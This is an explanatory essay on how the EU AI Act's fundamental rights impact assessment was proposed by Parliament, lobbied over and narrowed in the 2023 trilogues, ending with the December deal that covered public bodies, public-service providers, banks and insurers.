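# Fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

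## What did the European Parliament ask for?

During negotiations on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the European Parliament tried to add a duty that was not in the European Commission's April 2021 proposal. Nearly everyone who planned to use a high-risk AI system would first have had to describe in writing how that use might affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and the right to a fair trial. This is called a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted the Act in 2024 with a much narrower version of the duty in Article 27.

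### The terms of the Act

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, barely regulates most systems, and applies most of its rules to a class in between, the high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists these uses, and the FRIA concerns only the systems on that list. The Commission's version had eight categories (Ceraulo and Reis 2023, *CDT Europe’s AI Bulletin*): biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, policing, migration, and the courts.

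The Act also distinguishes the provider of a system from its deployer. A firm that develops a tool for screening job applications and sells it under its own name is a provider. An employer that runs the tool on real applicants is a deployer. The Commission's draft called the deployer the "user". Alexandra Geese, a Green member of Parliament, proposed "deployer" in a June 2022 amendment (reproduced on Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work). Parliament adopted the word but kept the Commission's definition.

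EU law already required a similar assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), a legal opinion hosted by the campaign group Avaaz, lists what a DPIA must contain. Whoever decides why and how to process the data, which for an AI system will usually be the deployer, must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures against those risks.

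For a law like the AI Act, the Commission writes a proposal. Parliament and the Council then each settle a mandate, the position their negotiators must defend. The negotiators meet behind closed doors in trilogues, with the Commission present, until they agree on one text. The AI Act trilogues opened on 14 June 2023, the day Parliament voted its mandate.

### The gap in the Commission's proposal

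The Commission's proposal put most of the work on providers. They had to run a risk management system that covered risks to fundamental rights and show before sale that the product met the Act's requirements, which they would check themselves for most Annex III uses. Deployers had a short list of duties in Article 29: to follow the provider's instructions, feed the system relevant data, monitor it and keep its logs. The clause closest to an impact assessment required deployers to use the provider's information when they carried out a data protection impact assessment, "where applicable", so it added no assessment beyond those already required by data protection law.

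EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), a paper by a network of digital rights groups and several allies, gave the main reason for thinking the Commission's draft required too little. Many of a system's risks come from where and why it is used, and the provider knows little about either. For example, a facial authentication system may meet every technical requirement in the Act and still subject people to disproportionate surveillance once a shopping centre installs it. The shopping centre could foresee this, but the draft did not require it to assess the risk. EDRi also worried that if only providers assess the risks, large technology firms will end up setting the terms on which public services run.

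The Council's mandate, settled by the member states on 6 December 2022, did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment. In a negotiating table from late 2023 (Council of the EU, 2023), the Commission's and the Council's columns are blank where Parliament's has the assessment. The Council kept the Commission's clause on data protection impact assessments word for word. It added a duty for deployers to cooperate with the authorities and a duty for public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems, but exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from registering.

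### Where the idea came from

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the FRIA to the human rights impact assessment, in which a company identifies how a project harms the rights of the people around it and what could be done about that. The method is associated with the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights, and Mantelero's examples include assessments of the Bisha mine in Eritrea and of the Kayelekera mine. ("Human rights" is the usual term in international law and "fundamental rights" the usual term inside the EU; the substance is much the same.) Companies have mostly used these assessments after trouble had started, and could decide which recommendations to follow. The FRIA, like the DPIA, is compulsory and must be done before the first use, but it has to consider each affected right in its own terms, while a DPIA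 considers rights from the perspective of data protection.

The Dutch interior ministry had already developed an assessment of human rights and algorithms, known as IAMA. In a speech in Brussels in March 2022, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, asked whether the checks in the draft Act and in privacy law were enough.

Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and Dragoș Tudorache of the liberal group Renew were the co-rapporteurs, the two members who steered the Act through Parliament. Their draft report of 20 April 2022 gave deployers several new duties but left out the FRIA, which AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint statement by campaign groups, called the "crucial obligation". Three weeks later Benifei told a committee meeting that he would ask for an impact assessment, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial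 intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. He did so in June, when members tabled some 3,000 amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists a new Article 29a among his amendments.

The final text most clearly resembles an amendment of 13 June 2022 by Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left group, which Parltrack gives in full. Its list of what an assessment should contain follows EDRi's paper almost point by point, and it already included the six-week consultation and the duty not to use a system whose risks the deployer could not mitigate. On 11 January 2023, according to Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems*, the co-rapporteurs were discussing compromise amendments that included a FRIA. The elements under discussion were recognisably from the same list: geographical scope, risks for particular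 groups, the environment, and compliance with existing law. The European Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties adopted the joint report in May, and the full Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, adopting the FRIA as Article 29a (Amendment 413).

S&D pushed hardest in public for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). In a committee debate on 30 June 2022, Benifei called it a crucial point missing from the proposal, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported that several other groups shared the S&D position. The Parliament Magazine reported that most political groups felt it was missing. The Left had tabled its own version, and Geese's amendments for the Greens included a duty on deployers to identify the groups likely to be affected. The reported doubts came from the centre-right European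 People's Party, where Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune warned about hindering AI development and about unclear definitions, but these were complaints about the regulation in general and neither singled out the FRIA. The final vote was 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's own summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, but it doesn't show how much support the FRIA had, because MEPs were voting on the whole package, in which the FRIA was one article among hundreds of changes.

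### Who had to carry out the assessment

Article 29a applied to every deployer of an Annex III system, except systems for managing and operating critical infrastructure. It covered banks, schools, recruitment agencies and police forces that used such systems. ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), a civil society group's response to the vote, listed the inclusion of companies as well as public institutions among the improvements on the Commission's text.

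The reach of the duty also depended on which systems counted as high-risk. Parliament added systems to Annex III, including some for monitoring borders and for influencing voters. But it also allowed a provider to conclude that its system, although on the list, posed no significant risk. The provider had to notify the authority, which could object. Pop, in *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, saw a possible loophole in this. Under this rule, a provider's judgement about its own product could exempt every customer from the FRIA.

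### What the assessment had to contain

The European Parliament's text set nine minimum elements for the assessment, lettered (a) to (j) with no (i). Most go back to Konečná's amendment, and the differences between the two texts show how much Parliament had cut before the Council saw the proposal.

| Element in Article 29a (June 2023) | Konečná's version (June 2022) |
|---|---|
| (a) Purpose of the use | Same |
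| (b) Where and for how long | Same |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | Same, in a separate article |
| (d) Compliance with EU and national fundamental rights law | Also accessibility law and the AI Act itself |
| (e) Reasonably foreseeable impact on fundamental rights | Likely impact, including indirect effects |
| (f) Specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people | Also whether the use would deepen existing inequalities |
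| (g) Reasonably foreseeable harm to the environment | Foreseeable impact, including energy consumption |
| (h) Detailed plan to mitigate the harms | Clear steps, with an estimate of how well they would work |
| (j) Governance: human oversight, complaints, redress | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Any other negative impact on the public interest |

For example, a town that wanted to use software to help decide who is eligible for social benefits would have to describe the scheme under points (a) to (c), stating which benefit, districts and claimants it covers and for how long. Under point (d), the town would have to confirm that the use complies with the law, including equality law. Points (e) and (f) are the core of the assessment. They would require the town to consider claimants whom the software might wrongly turn away and, separately, people for whom an error would be worse or more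 likely, such as claimants with disabilities or with little command of the language. Point (g), which came from the campaigners' list, covers harm to the environment, which is not obviously a question of individual rights.

Under (h), the town would write down how it planned to address the problems it had found. Under (j), which Parliament added, it would name the staff who oversee the software and explain how a rejected claimant could complain and get a remedy. This addition ties the assessment to what happens after the system goes live.

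Article 29a listed the headings a deployer had to fill in, but it gave no method for the assessment and no scale for judging how serious or probable a harm was. Mantelero counts these missing parameters among the weaknesses of Parliament's version, though he otherwise views it favourably and finds it more detailed than the law that followed.

### What followed from it

If the deployer could not identify a detailed mitigation plan, it had to refrain from using the system and inform both the provider and the national supervisory authority without undue delay. The authority then had to take the information into account when it investigated risky systems. Lawrence-Archer summarises this as a duty not to deploy where the risks cannot be mitigated, but the wording was a little weaker. The duty applied when the deployer had no such plan, whereas Konečná had asked for "adequate steps", and the deployer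 judged its own plan without needing an authority's approval. Even so, this was the provision under which a FRIA could lead to a decision not to deploy.

The duty applied to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer could draw on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment, so a chain of clinics, for example, would not have had to start again at each site. If the deployer later found that the assessment no longer held, it had to do a new one. Konečná would have required a FRIA for each new deployment.

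During the assessment, the deployer had to notify the supervisory authority and "relevant stakeholders", and involve representatives of the people likely to be affected. The article named equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection agencies and the social partners, meaning trade unions and employers' organisations. Those consulted had six weeks to respond. The deployer had to involve them only "to best extent possible", and did not have to follow their advice or explain why it had not. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt from this step, though they could take it voluntarily and, as Lawrence-Archer points out, still had to do the assessment itself. Public authorities could also skip the consultation in the exceptional cases, such as threats to public security, in which the Act allows the use of a system before it has passed its conformity check.

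EDRi and Konečná wanted every deployer to publish the findings of its FRIA. Article 29a required only a summary, and only from public authorities and "gatekeepers", the very large platform companies covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act. The summary would go into the EU database where these deployers had to register their use of high-risk systems. Ordinary banks and employers did not have to publish anything from their FRIAs.

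The last paragraph required a deployer that already owed a DPIA to carry out the two assessments together. This was Parliament's answer to the overlap between them, which opponents of the FRIA would soon make their main argument. It also required the deployer to publish the DPIA "as an addendum". It is unclear how this was meant to work for a private company with no published FRIA to attach it to, and another of Parliament's amendments called only for a summary of the DPIA. The addendum requirement looks like a leftover from Konečná's draft, where it made sense because every deployer published its results.

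## Who lobbied for and against the assessment, and what did they argue?

Supporters of Article 29a wrote open letters about it from July to November 2023, while opponents mostly gave it a paragraph or two in long position papers on the whole Act. This makes the support easier to see than the opposition. Neither the letters nor the position papers record what lobbyists told ministers and officials in private.

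### The campaign for the assessment

On 10 July, the Spanish Presidency asked the member states, for which it was negotiating, how flexible they could be, according to Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request*. Two days later, 150 civil society organisations published a joint statement on the trilogues, which Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023) reproduces in full. The first of its 18 demands concerned the FRIA. It would require every deployer, public or private, to carry out an assessment before each deployment of a high-risk system, publish it, and involve civil society and the people affected. Parliament's text required less on all three points.

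The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) backed Parliament's version on 25 July, Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*.

The one letter devoted entirely to the FRIA came from academics. The Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre, launched it on 12 September on the initiative of Gianclaudio Malgieri, Vincenzo Tiani and Alessandro Mantelero, whose later article on the history of the FRIA therefore comes from someone who had campaigned for it. According to Tafani (2023), in *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, more than 100 academics had signed by then, and the Italian news agency ANSA put the number above 150 on 27 September. They wanted negotiators to keep the duty for public and private institutions and to strengthen it with:

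- clear parameters for assessing the impact on rights
- meaningful public summaries of the results
- participation of the people affected, especially vulnerable people
- involvement of independent public authorities in the assessment, in audits, or in both.

The request for parameters addressed the lack of a method in Parliament's text.

Agence Europe's *'AI Act', some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI* reports that on 28 September more than sixty organisations signed a letter on the rule of law. The letter appears online as Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*. In it, the signatories asked for a FRIA for every high-risk system, with findings open to public scrutiny and feedback. They pointed out that the EU's Digital Services Act already required very large online platforms to assess their risks. They also insisted that police forces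 should do FRIAs.

Twelve organisations wrote to the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, on 23 October, the day before a trilogue. Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), as the letter was titled, was mainly about policing and migration. It mentioned FRIAs once, as an achievement that Parliament should not let others dilute. Eight of the twelve had also signed the September letter, so adding up the signatures on these letters would exaggerate the size of the campaign.

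In November the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions joined the lobbying for the assessment. Together they represent more than 60 public authorities that enforce or promote fundamental rights under national law. By then the Council was offering to accept a FRIA for public bodies only. Equinet's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* called on negotiators to keep private firms in scope, specify what deployers must record, and keep the duty to consult. The networks had a stake in that duty because Parliament's text named equality bodies among those to consult.

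### The case against

Four trade associations objected to Article 29a in writing. Bitkom, which represents more than 2,200 companies in the German digital economy, did so on 13 July. Its paper *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) argued that the article would be "double regulation" because the Act's other requirements already protected fundamental rights and deployers would merely end up confirming what providers had found.

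The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other firms in wholesale markets, offered a redraft the same month. AFME's *EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023) proposed limiting the FRIA to systems on the Annex III list that the provider had judged not to pose a significant risk. Parliament's own rules would not have classed those systems as high-risk. For systems that did pose a significant risk, the deployer could have relied on the provider's assessment. The redraft also removed the check against fundamental rights law, the mitigation plan, the consultation and the published summary. It still required the deployer to hold back from using a system if it found a significant risk of harm.

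The Federation of German Industries (BDI) published *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* on 19 September (Khubbeeva, 2023). It called the FRIA an "unjustified market entry barrier" and asked for the article's "deletion or clarification", though it welcomed the special provision for small firms. On 16 October DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a European technology association, described the FRIA as "unnecessary at best" and possibly irrelevant to many industrial and business-to-business systems. In a summary published two days later, *AI Act trilogues* (2023), it said negotiators should reject the FRIA. As a fallback, it asked for permission to combine the FRIA with other assessments. Parliament's text already required this where a data protection assessment was due.

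Other business groups had different priorities. BusinessEurope's *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (2023), published on 29 November, days before the final talks, covered general-purpose AI and product liability but did not mention the FRIA. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Position statement on the current trilogue negotiations on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) did not mention it either, although the committee complained that the Act duplicated banking rules.

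Lobbies could also narrow the FRIA without mentioning it, because the duty depended on the list of high-risk uses. Insurance Europe protested in *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022) when the Council added insurance to that list in December 2022. In September 2023, it still argued in *Key messages in view of the ongoing trilogue discussions* for taking insurance off the list, which would have freed insurers from the FRIA. Insurance Europe also welcomed the rule that let providers declare a listed system harmless. So did the four associations above, though they opposed the requirement to notify the authorities. The rule-of-law letter called on negotiators to remove the rule because it would also release deployers from their obligations.

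No 2023 statement by the Commission on Article 29a has been found, and some objections are known only secondhand. *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023), a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post, reports that the Council and unnamed critics feared the burden would scare companies away from using AI in Europe. The campaign group Avaaz argued against the claim that self-regulation was the only way to avoid heavy-handed rules, but did not say who had made it.

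### Overlap with the data protection assessment

DIGITALEUROPE and AFME both objected that the fundamental rights impact assessment overlapped with the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The fullest reply is a legal opinion that Alex Lawrence-Archer wrote for AWO, a legal agency, in August 2023. Avaaz commissioned and published the opinion, and supplied the question, the opposing arguments and some of the facts. The legal analysis may still be right, but it was written to argue Avaaz's side.

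Lawrence-Archer accepts much of the objection, agreeing that most of Parliament's elements correspond to something a DPIA already requires. Like Parliament, Lawrence-Archer answers that a deployer can do both assessments at once.

The case for a separate duty is that a DPIA can miss serious harms, because the GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Lawrence-Archer imagines a border agency that uses software to predict where unseaworthy boats will appear, and sends its patrols accordingly. The software uses data about boats and none about the people in them, so the GDPR requires no DPIA, yet people may drown if the prediction is wrong. Some of the other examples are weaker. A navigation app that sends traffic through quiet streets may harm the residents, and a railway's pricing software may hurt people who live far from work, but neither use was clearly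 on the Annex III list, so Parliament's FRIA would probably have missed them too.

The scope of a DPIA is less clear when the law does require one. The GDPR refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and EU guidelines of 2017 say that these may include free speech and freedom from discrimination. A conscientious DPIA could therefore cover much of what a FRIA would. Lawrence-Archer replies that official guidance in France, the Netherlands and Ireland steers organisations towards leaks and data security. The Irish regulator's examples of risks include improper disclosure but not discrimination by a biased algorithm. The guidance doesn't show what the assessments themselves contain, and organisations rarely publish them. Lawrence-Archer concedes that the point can't be proved conclusively, and the statement that few organisations look at rights more broadly comes from the client.

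The differences in procedure are clearer. The GDPR requires organisations to consult the people affected only "where appropriate" and does not require them to publish the assessment. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the authority, which then decides whether to intervene. Parliament's text instead required the deployer not to use the system if it had no mitigation plan. AFME's redraft would have removed the plan, the consultation and the publication, making the FRIA much more like the duplicate AFME said it was. The overlap is still in dispute. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that letting deployers refer to their DPIA could narrow the FRIA to data protection risks.

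### The provider's own risk assessment

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to manage risks, and Parliament had amended it to name fundamental rights. BDI concluded that a second assessment by the deployer would add nothing. Bitkom added that deployers already had to monitor the system while they used it.

Lawrence-Archer replies, as EDRi had in 2022, that the provider knows too little about how the system will be used. Software that predicts problem-solving skill does little harm when it sets the starting level in an online game, but may do a lot when it sorts applicants for government jobs. The example overstates the point a little. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so a provider that sells the software for recruitment must already consider job applicants. But it can't know who applies to a particular employer, how much weight the staff give the score, or whether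 anyone will look again at a rejected application. Monitoring can reveal such problems, but only once the system is in use and may already have harmed someone.

The industry's own papers support this reply. On general-purpose AI, the associations opposed placing duties on the developers of large models, arguing that developers cannot foresee every use. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that deployers better understand the final use and context. CCIA Europe, another technology association, made the same argument about generative AI in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023). If deployers know the context best, they are also the obvious choice to assess how a system will affect rights in that context.

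BDI's position was also inconsistent. It called the FRIA redundant because Parliament had added fundamental rights to Article 9, but in the same paper it objected to that addition as too broad and undefined for anyone to evaluate meaningfully. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Article 9 risk assessment to deal primarily with health and safety because it considered fundamental rights "more subjective and case-specific". If the negotiators had met all of both associations' demands, neither providers nor deployers would have had a clear duty under the Act to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

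### Whether deployers could do the work

AFME made the most specific version of this objection, arguing that a FRIA may require extensive knowledge of the training data and the system's workings, which a bank that has bought its software does not have. It said the bank may also be unable to write a detailed mitigation plan, because many remedies belong in the development phase. AFME pointed out that a bank able to retrain the system itself would count as a provider.

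Avaaz answered that a deployer doesn't need to repair the software. Its brief for the negotiators, *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI*, suggests making the provider fix the problem, changing how the system is used, or auditing it before use. The brief cites a Croatian tool for predicting employability that counted having a child under three against women but did not show men the question. An employment agency could have discovered this with little technical knowledge by filling in the form twice, once as a woman and once as a man. Other problems are harder to find and fix, and a small customer may have little power over a large software company.

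DIGITALEUROPE called the burden "substantial", but none of the four associations estimated its cost in their objections to Article 29a. Avaaz predicted savings on lawsuits and damaged reputations, also without an estimate, and cited a group of investors with €1.55 trillion in assets who had told the Commission that human rights impact assessments reduce exposure to liability. Avaaz's brief also said that lawmakers could restrict the duty to the riskiest uses, such as medicine, policing and border control. This was a large concession because it would have exempted most employers and banks, which the civil society coalition wanted the duty to cover.

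Avaaz polled 800 people working in small and medium-sized firms in Spain in September 2023 to show that small firms did not mind the duty. One in three was using or developing AI at work, and three in four planned to use it within three years. 85.2% agreed that the law should require all companies to assess the impact on human rights before deploying high-risk AI. From a list of possible benefits, 44.5% chose help with long-term planning, the most popular option, and 12.7% saw no benefit.

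With a random sample of 800, chance would shift the main result by only two or three percentage points. The design is a bigger problem. The brief does not explain how Avaaz found the respondents, print the full questionnaire, or separate owners and managers from other staff. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, especially when agreeing commits them to nothing, and many of these respondents would not have had to pay for an assessment or carry it out. The poll is some evidence that the idea was not unpopular among people who work in small Spanish firms, but it can't show that the firms had the means to do a FRIA or that their owners wanted one. Another result lends the objection some support, since 47.8% of those in favour said they would want help from the Commission or a regulator.

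Whether small firms should have been exempt from the whole assessment, not just the consultation, depends partly on whether they do less harm. In an earlier, separate dispute, the financial lobbies AFME and Insurance Europe both opposed leaving small providers' systems off the high-risk list, arguing that risk depends on what a system does and not on the size of the company behind it. The same reasoning applies to a small employer that uses hiring software.

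### Whether private firms should be exempt

No association appears to have argued publicly that private firms should be exempt from the FRIA because human rights duties fall first on states. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights offers some support for that argument, since it is addressed to the EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. BDI came closest when it wrote that governments, not enterprises, should evaluate risks to democracy, but it was discussing a different article, on the developers of large models.

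According to Wolters Kluwer, the Council gave another reason for limiting the FRIA to public authorities: private companies would face similar obligations under a planned directive on corporate due diligence. That directive would require large companies to look for human rights abuses in their business and supply chains. Equinet replied that the directive's requirements were more limited, so people would have less protection against a private deployer than against a public one.

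Equinet also called the private sector a major source of violations, rejecting the premise that the state is the main danger. EU equality law already binds private employers, whether or not the Charter does. The bodies that enforce this law bring cases against the deployer and need evidence of what its system did, which is especially hard to get when the system is opaque. A FRIA limited to public authorities would not provide that evidence in cases against private employers or banks.

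## How was the obligation narrowed between July and December 2023?

Spain took over the Council Presidency at the start of July 2023, and within ten days it was asking the other governments to accept a FRIA for public authorities alone. Over the next five months, negotiators restored the obligation for some private firms but cut most of what Parliament had wanted the assessment to contain and lead to.

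| Date | Text | Who would have to do a FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's mandate | Every deployer of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure |
| 10 July | Presidency's first proposal | Public-sector users |
| By 13 November | Three Council options, described by Wolters Kluwer | Public authorities |
| 24 November | Joint draft and Presidency's proposal | Public bodies and private actors providing services of general interest |
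| 8 December (full text 26 January 2024) | Political deal | Public bodies, private operators providing public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |

### The proposal of 10 July

Before a trilogue, the Presidency sends the member states a note in which it describes the compromises it has in mind and asks how flexible they can be. National officials discuss the details in a working party, and the member states' ambassadors to the EU then revise the mandate. The FRIA first came up in the note of 10 July, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The later notes have the same title but different dates.

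The Presidency was willing to include the duty "for the sake of reaching a comprehensive compromise", with four changes:

- Only public-sector users of high-risk systems would do a FRIA.
- They would do it only for aspects that other legal duties, such as the DPIA, did not cover.
- Where the Act already gave the provider a duty, on risk management, training data or information for users, the user would only check that the provider had complied, and would then concentrate on the risks that remained.
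- The six-week consultation would disappear or become voluntary.

The second and third changes addressed the industry's complaint about overlap. A town that bought software for assessing benefit claims would have covered privacy in its data protection impact assessment, checked that the provider had met its obligations, and used the fundamental rights impact assessment only for the remaining risks.

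The Presidency had not yet drafted an article. It planned to agree on the principles with Parliament at the second trilogue on 18 July and leave the wording to officials. The other topic that day was support for innovation. The Council wanted to let developers test high-risk systems in real conditions outside the supervised schemes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes, and Parliament's text had no such provision. The Presidency wrote of a compromise "in this negotiating package", which suggests that it hoped to compromise on the FRIA in return for concessions on innovation, although it did not propose a specific trade.

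In July, the trilogue settled most of the innovation chapter but not the FRIA. The Presidency listed the July agreements in a Council note of 25 September, and Article 29a was not among them. The note mentioned that the ambassadors had revised the mandate on 14 July, but it did not state whether they had accepted a FRIA or give a reason for the delay.

### Two trilogues without the FRIA

The FRIA was not among the topics for the next two trilogues, on 2 and 3 October and on 24 October, but both dealt with the classification of high-risk systems, which limited the systems the duty could cover. Like Parliament's text, the Presidency's September proposal let a provider declare a listed system harmless. The provider would apply three criteria and, instead of notifying the authority, document its reasoning, register the system in a database and face random checks. The negotiators did not agree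 on the classification mechanism at the earlier trilogue, in Strasbourg, but settled it on 24 October.

The Presidency returned to fundamental rights between the two meetings, circulating three discussion papers on 13 October, on fundamental rights, sustainability and AI in the workplace. The news site Euractiv saw the papers and reported on them, and apDC's *AI Act* (2023), a post on a Portuguese consumer-law blog, reproduces the opening of that report. National officials were to discuss the papers the following week, and the ambassadors were then to revise the mandate in time for the next trilogue. But the Presidency did not include the FRIA among the topics for that trilogue in a Council note of 17 October.

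On 13 November, a Wolters Kluwer blog post described three options for the FRIA. The first kept Parliament's article but limited the assessment to matters that the rest of the Act did not cover. Users could ask the provider for information missing from the instructions, and would have to notify the authority. Under the second, broader option, users would send information to the authority on a template, such as an online form. The third had no separate article and merged the FRIA with the other requirements for high-risk systems. The options probably came from the October paper on fundamental rights, but the post does not identify their source, and the only evidence for the link is the timing.

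Eurocadres, a European trade union body for professional and managerial staff, complained in *AI Act being blunted?* that the Spanish Presidency wanted to shift the FRIA away from workplaces and require it only of developers. None of the Presidency's notes to the ambassadors proposed this. Eurocadres may have had the third option in mind, since most of the requirements for high-risk systems apply to providers. Its worry about workplaces was still justified, because all three options would have exempted private employers.

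### The joint draft and the Presidency's "light version"

By late November, officials from Parliament and the Council had a joint draft of Article 29a. In a Council note of 24 November, the Presidency placed this draft in a table between Parliament's text and its own proposal. The row was marked red because politicians still had to decide on the article at the final trilogue. Several passages were in square brackets.

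The draft covered "public authorities or private actors providing services of general interest". It was the first compromise text to include any private firms, and these words were not in brackets. Parliament's officials may therefore already have assumed that most private deployers would be exempt, although the text was in a red row and bound neither side.

Three passages were in brackets. The first was Parliament's requirement to verify that the use complied with fundamental rights law. The second concerned risks to vulnerable people and had two versions. One referred to the "specific risks of harm" and the other to the "possible adverse impact", with a reminder that the negotiators still had to define who counted as vulnerable. The third passage required deployers to fill in a template only for new elements or risks that the provider's instructions did not mention. It closely resembles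 the first two options that Wolters Kluwer had described.

The joint draft had already dropped much of Parliament's article, including the analysis of environmental harm, the consultation of the people affected and the published summary. It also dropped the mitigation plan, and with it the duty not to use a system without one. Instead, the deployer would describe the measures it would take if the risks materialised. Parliament wanted a hospital, for example, to work out how to reduce the harm before it switched a system on, while the joint draft would have let it start with a plan for what to do after something went wrong.

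The draft added one requirement, that every deployer that did a fundamental rights impact assessment send the results to the authority. Parliament had asked deployers only to notify the authority during the assessment. In effect, the draft replaced scrutiny by the public and the people affected with scrutiny by an official body.

The Presidency's own version left out the check against fundamental rights law. It still covered the specific risks to vulnerable people, and the Commission would produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, to simplify the work. The private firms in scope were those whose services a member state's public authorities classify as of general interest and therefore subject to public service obligations. Each government could therefore have influenced which firms in its country had to do a FRIA.

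The Presidency recommended this to the ambassadors as a "light version" that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with". It repeated the July conditions that deployers would assess only aspects not covered by other duties and risks the provider had not mitigated. However, the article attached to the note contained neither limit, so the duty in the draft was heavier than the one described to the ambassadors. The article required deployers to take the provider's information into account and, where a DPIA already met some of the obligations, to carry out the two assessments together. The Presidency's version also left out the bracketed sentence about new elements and risks, which came closest to the promised limit.

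Governments had probably not agreed to any FRIA before this. The Presidency cited a mandate from 20 October on real-world testing but none on the FRIA, and it asked the delegations whether they "would be open to the possibility" of including a FRIA. It also didn't attribute a view on the FRIA to any particular country in its notes, so it is unknown how governments divided over it.

Another Council note, of 28 November, covered general-purpose AI, governance and secondary legislation, and did not change the FRIA proposal. The ambassadors revised the mandate on 29 November and 1 December. They evidently accepted the light version, because the Presidency later described the final article as in line with that mandate.

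### The link to the bans and the police exceptions

In the note of 24 November, the Presidency told the member states that including some form of FRIA was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement with Parliament. It added that the matter was "closely linked" to the bans and the law enforcement exceptions, but did not explain how.

The bans and the police exceptions were among the hardest disputes in the negotiation. Parliament wanted to forbid police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other biometric data. It also wanted to ban predictive policing and the use of AI to recognise emotions in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The Council wanted to keep such tools available to the police and to exempt them from several of the Act's ordinary rules, including the duty to inform people that a system is reading their emotions. In October the Presidency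 suggested a package in which Parliament would accept fewer bans and most of the uses it had wanted to forbid would join the high-risk list, possibly with extra safeguards. By late November the Presidency was proposing to keep almost all the police exceptions.

There are two plausible explanations for the link. The first is that the Council was asking Parliament to give up a great deal on policing and could offer the FRIA, a protection for fundamental rights, in return. The second is that even the narrowest version of the FRIA would apply to police forces and border agencies, because they are public bodies. If a border agency could go on using emotion recognition because the negotiators had moved it from the banned list to the high-risk list, the agency would at least have to do a FRIA first. The Presidency may have had both reasons in mind.

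The documents do not establish that Parliament gave up any particular ban in exchange for the FRIA. The Presidency identified two other trades in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the final text. To keep the police exceptions, the Council agreed that data protection authorities, or authorities meeting the conditions of the EU's data protection law for police, would supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement. To keep a procedure for authorising the urgent use of systems that had not yet passed their conformity check, it restored the Commission's control over those authorisations. The Presidency did not mention the FRIA in connection with either trade.

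### The December deal and the entry of banks and insurers

The final trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December. The negotiations took 37 hours, according to Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023). The policing outcome was close to what the Presidency had sought. Real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces was banned with exceptions, emotion recognition was banned only in workplaces and schools, and the Council kept all the police exceptions in its revised mandate.

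The deal went further on the FRIA than the Presidency's proposal of two weeks earlier. According to the European Parliament's press release, the assessment was "applicable also to the insurance and banking sectors". Neither the joint draft nor the Presidency's text of 24 November had mentioned these sectors, so the extension came between that date and the end of the trilogue. The ambassadors may have authorised it when they revised the mandate, or the negotiators may have added it during the final talks.

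The record does not show who asked for banks and insurers to be covered. Parliament is the more likely source, since its text had covered those that used Annex III systems, while every known Council proposal had left them out unless they provided services of general interest. Parliament also credited MEPs with securing the FRIA in its press release, but it was advertising its success and did not say which side had proposed covering the two sectors. *S&Ds lead the way to world’s first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, from Benifei's S&D Group, was less reliable still. The group claimed a crucial role in introducing the FRIA and told readers that "companies using high-risk AI systems" would have to do one, although the deal exempted most of them.

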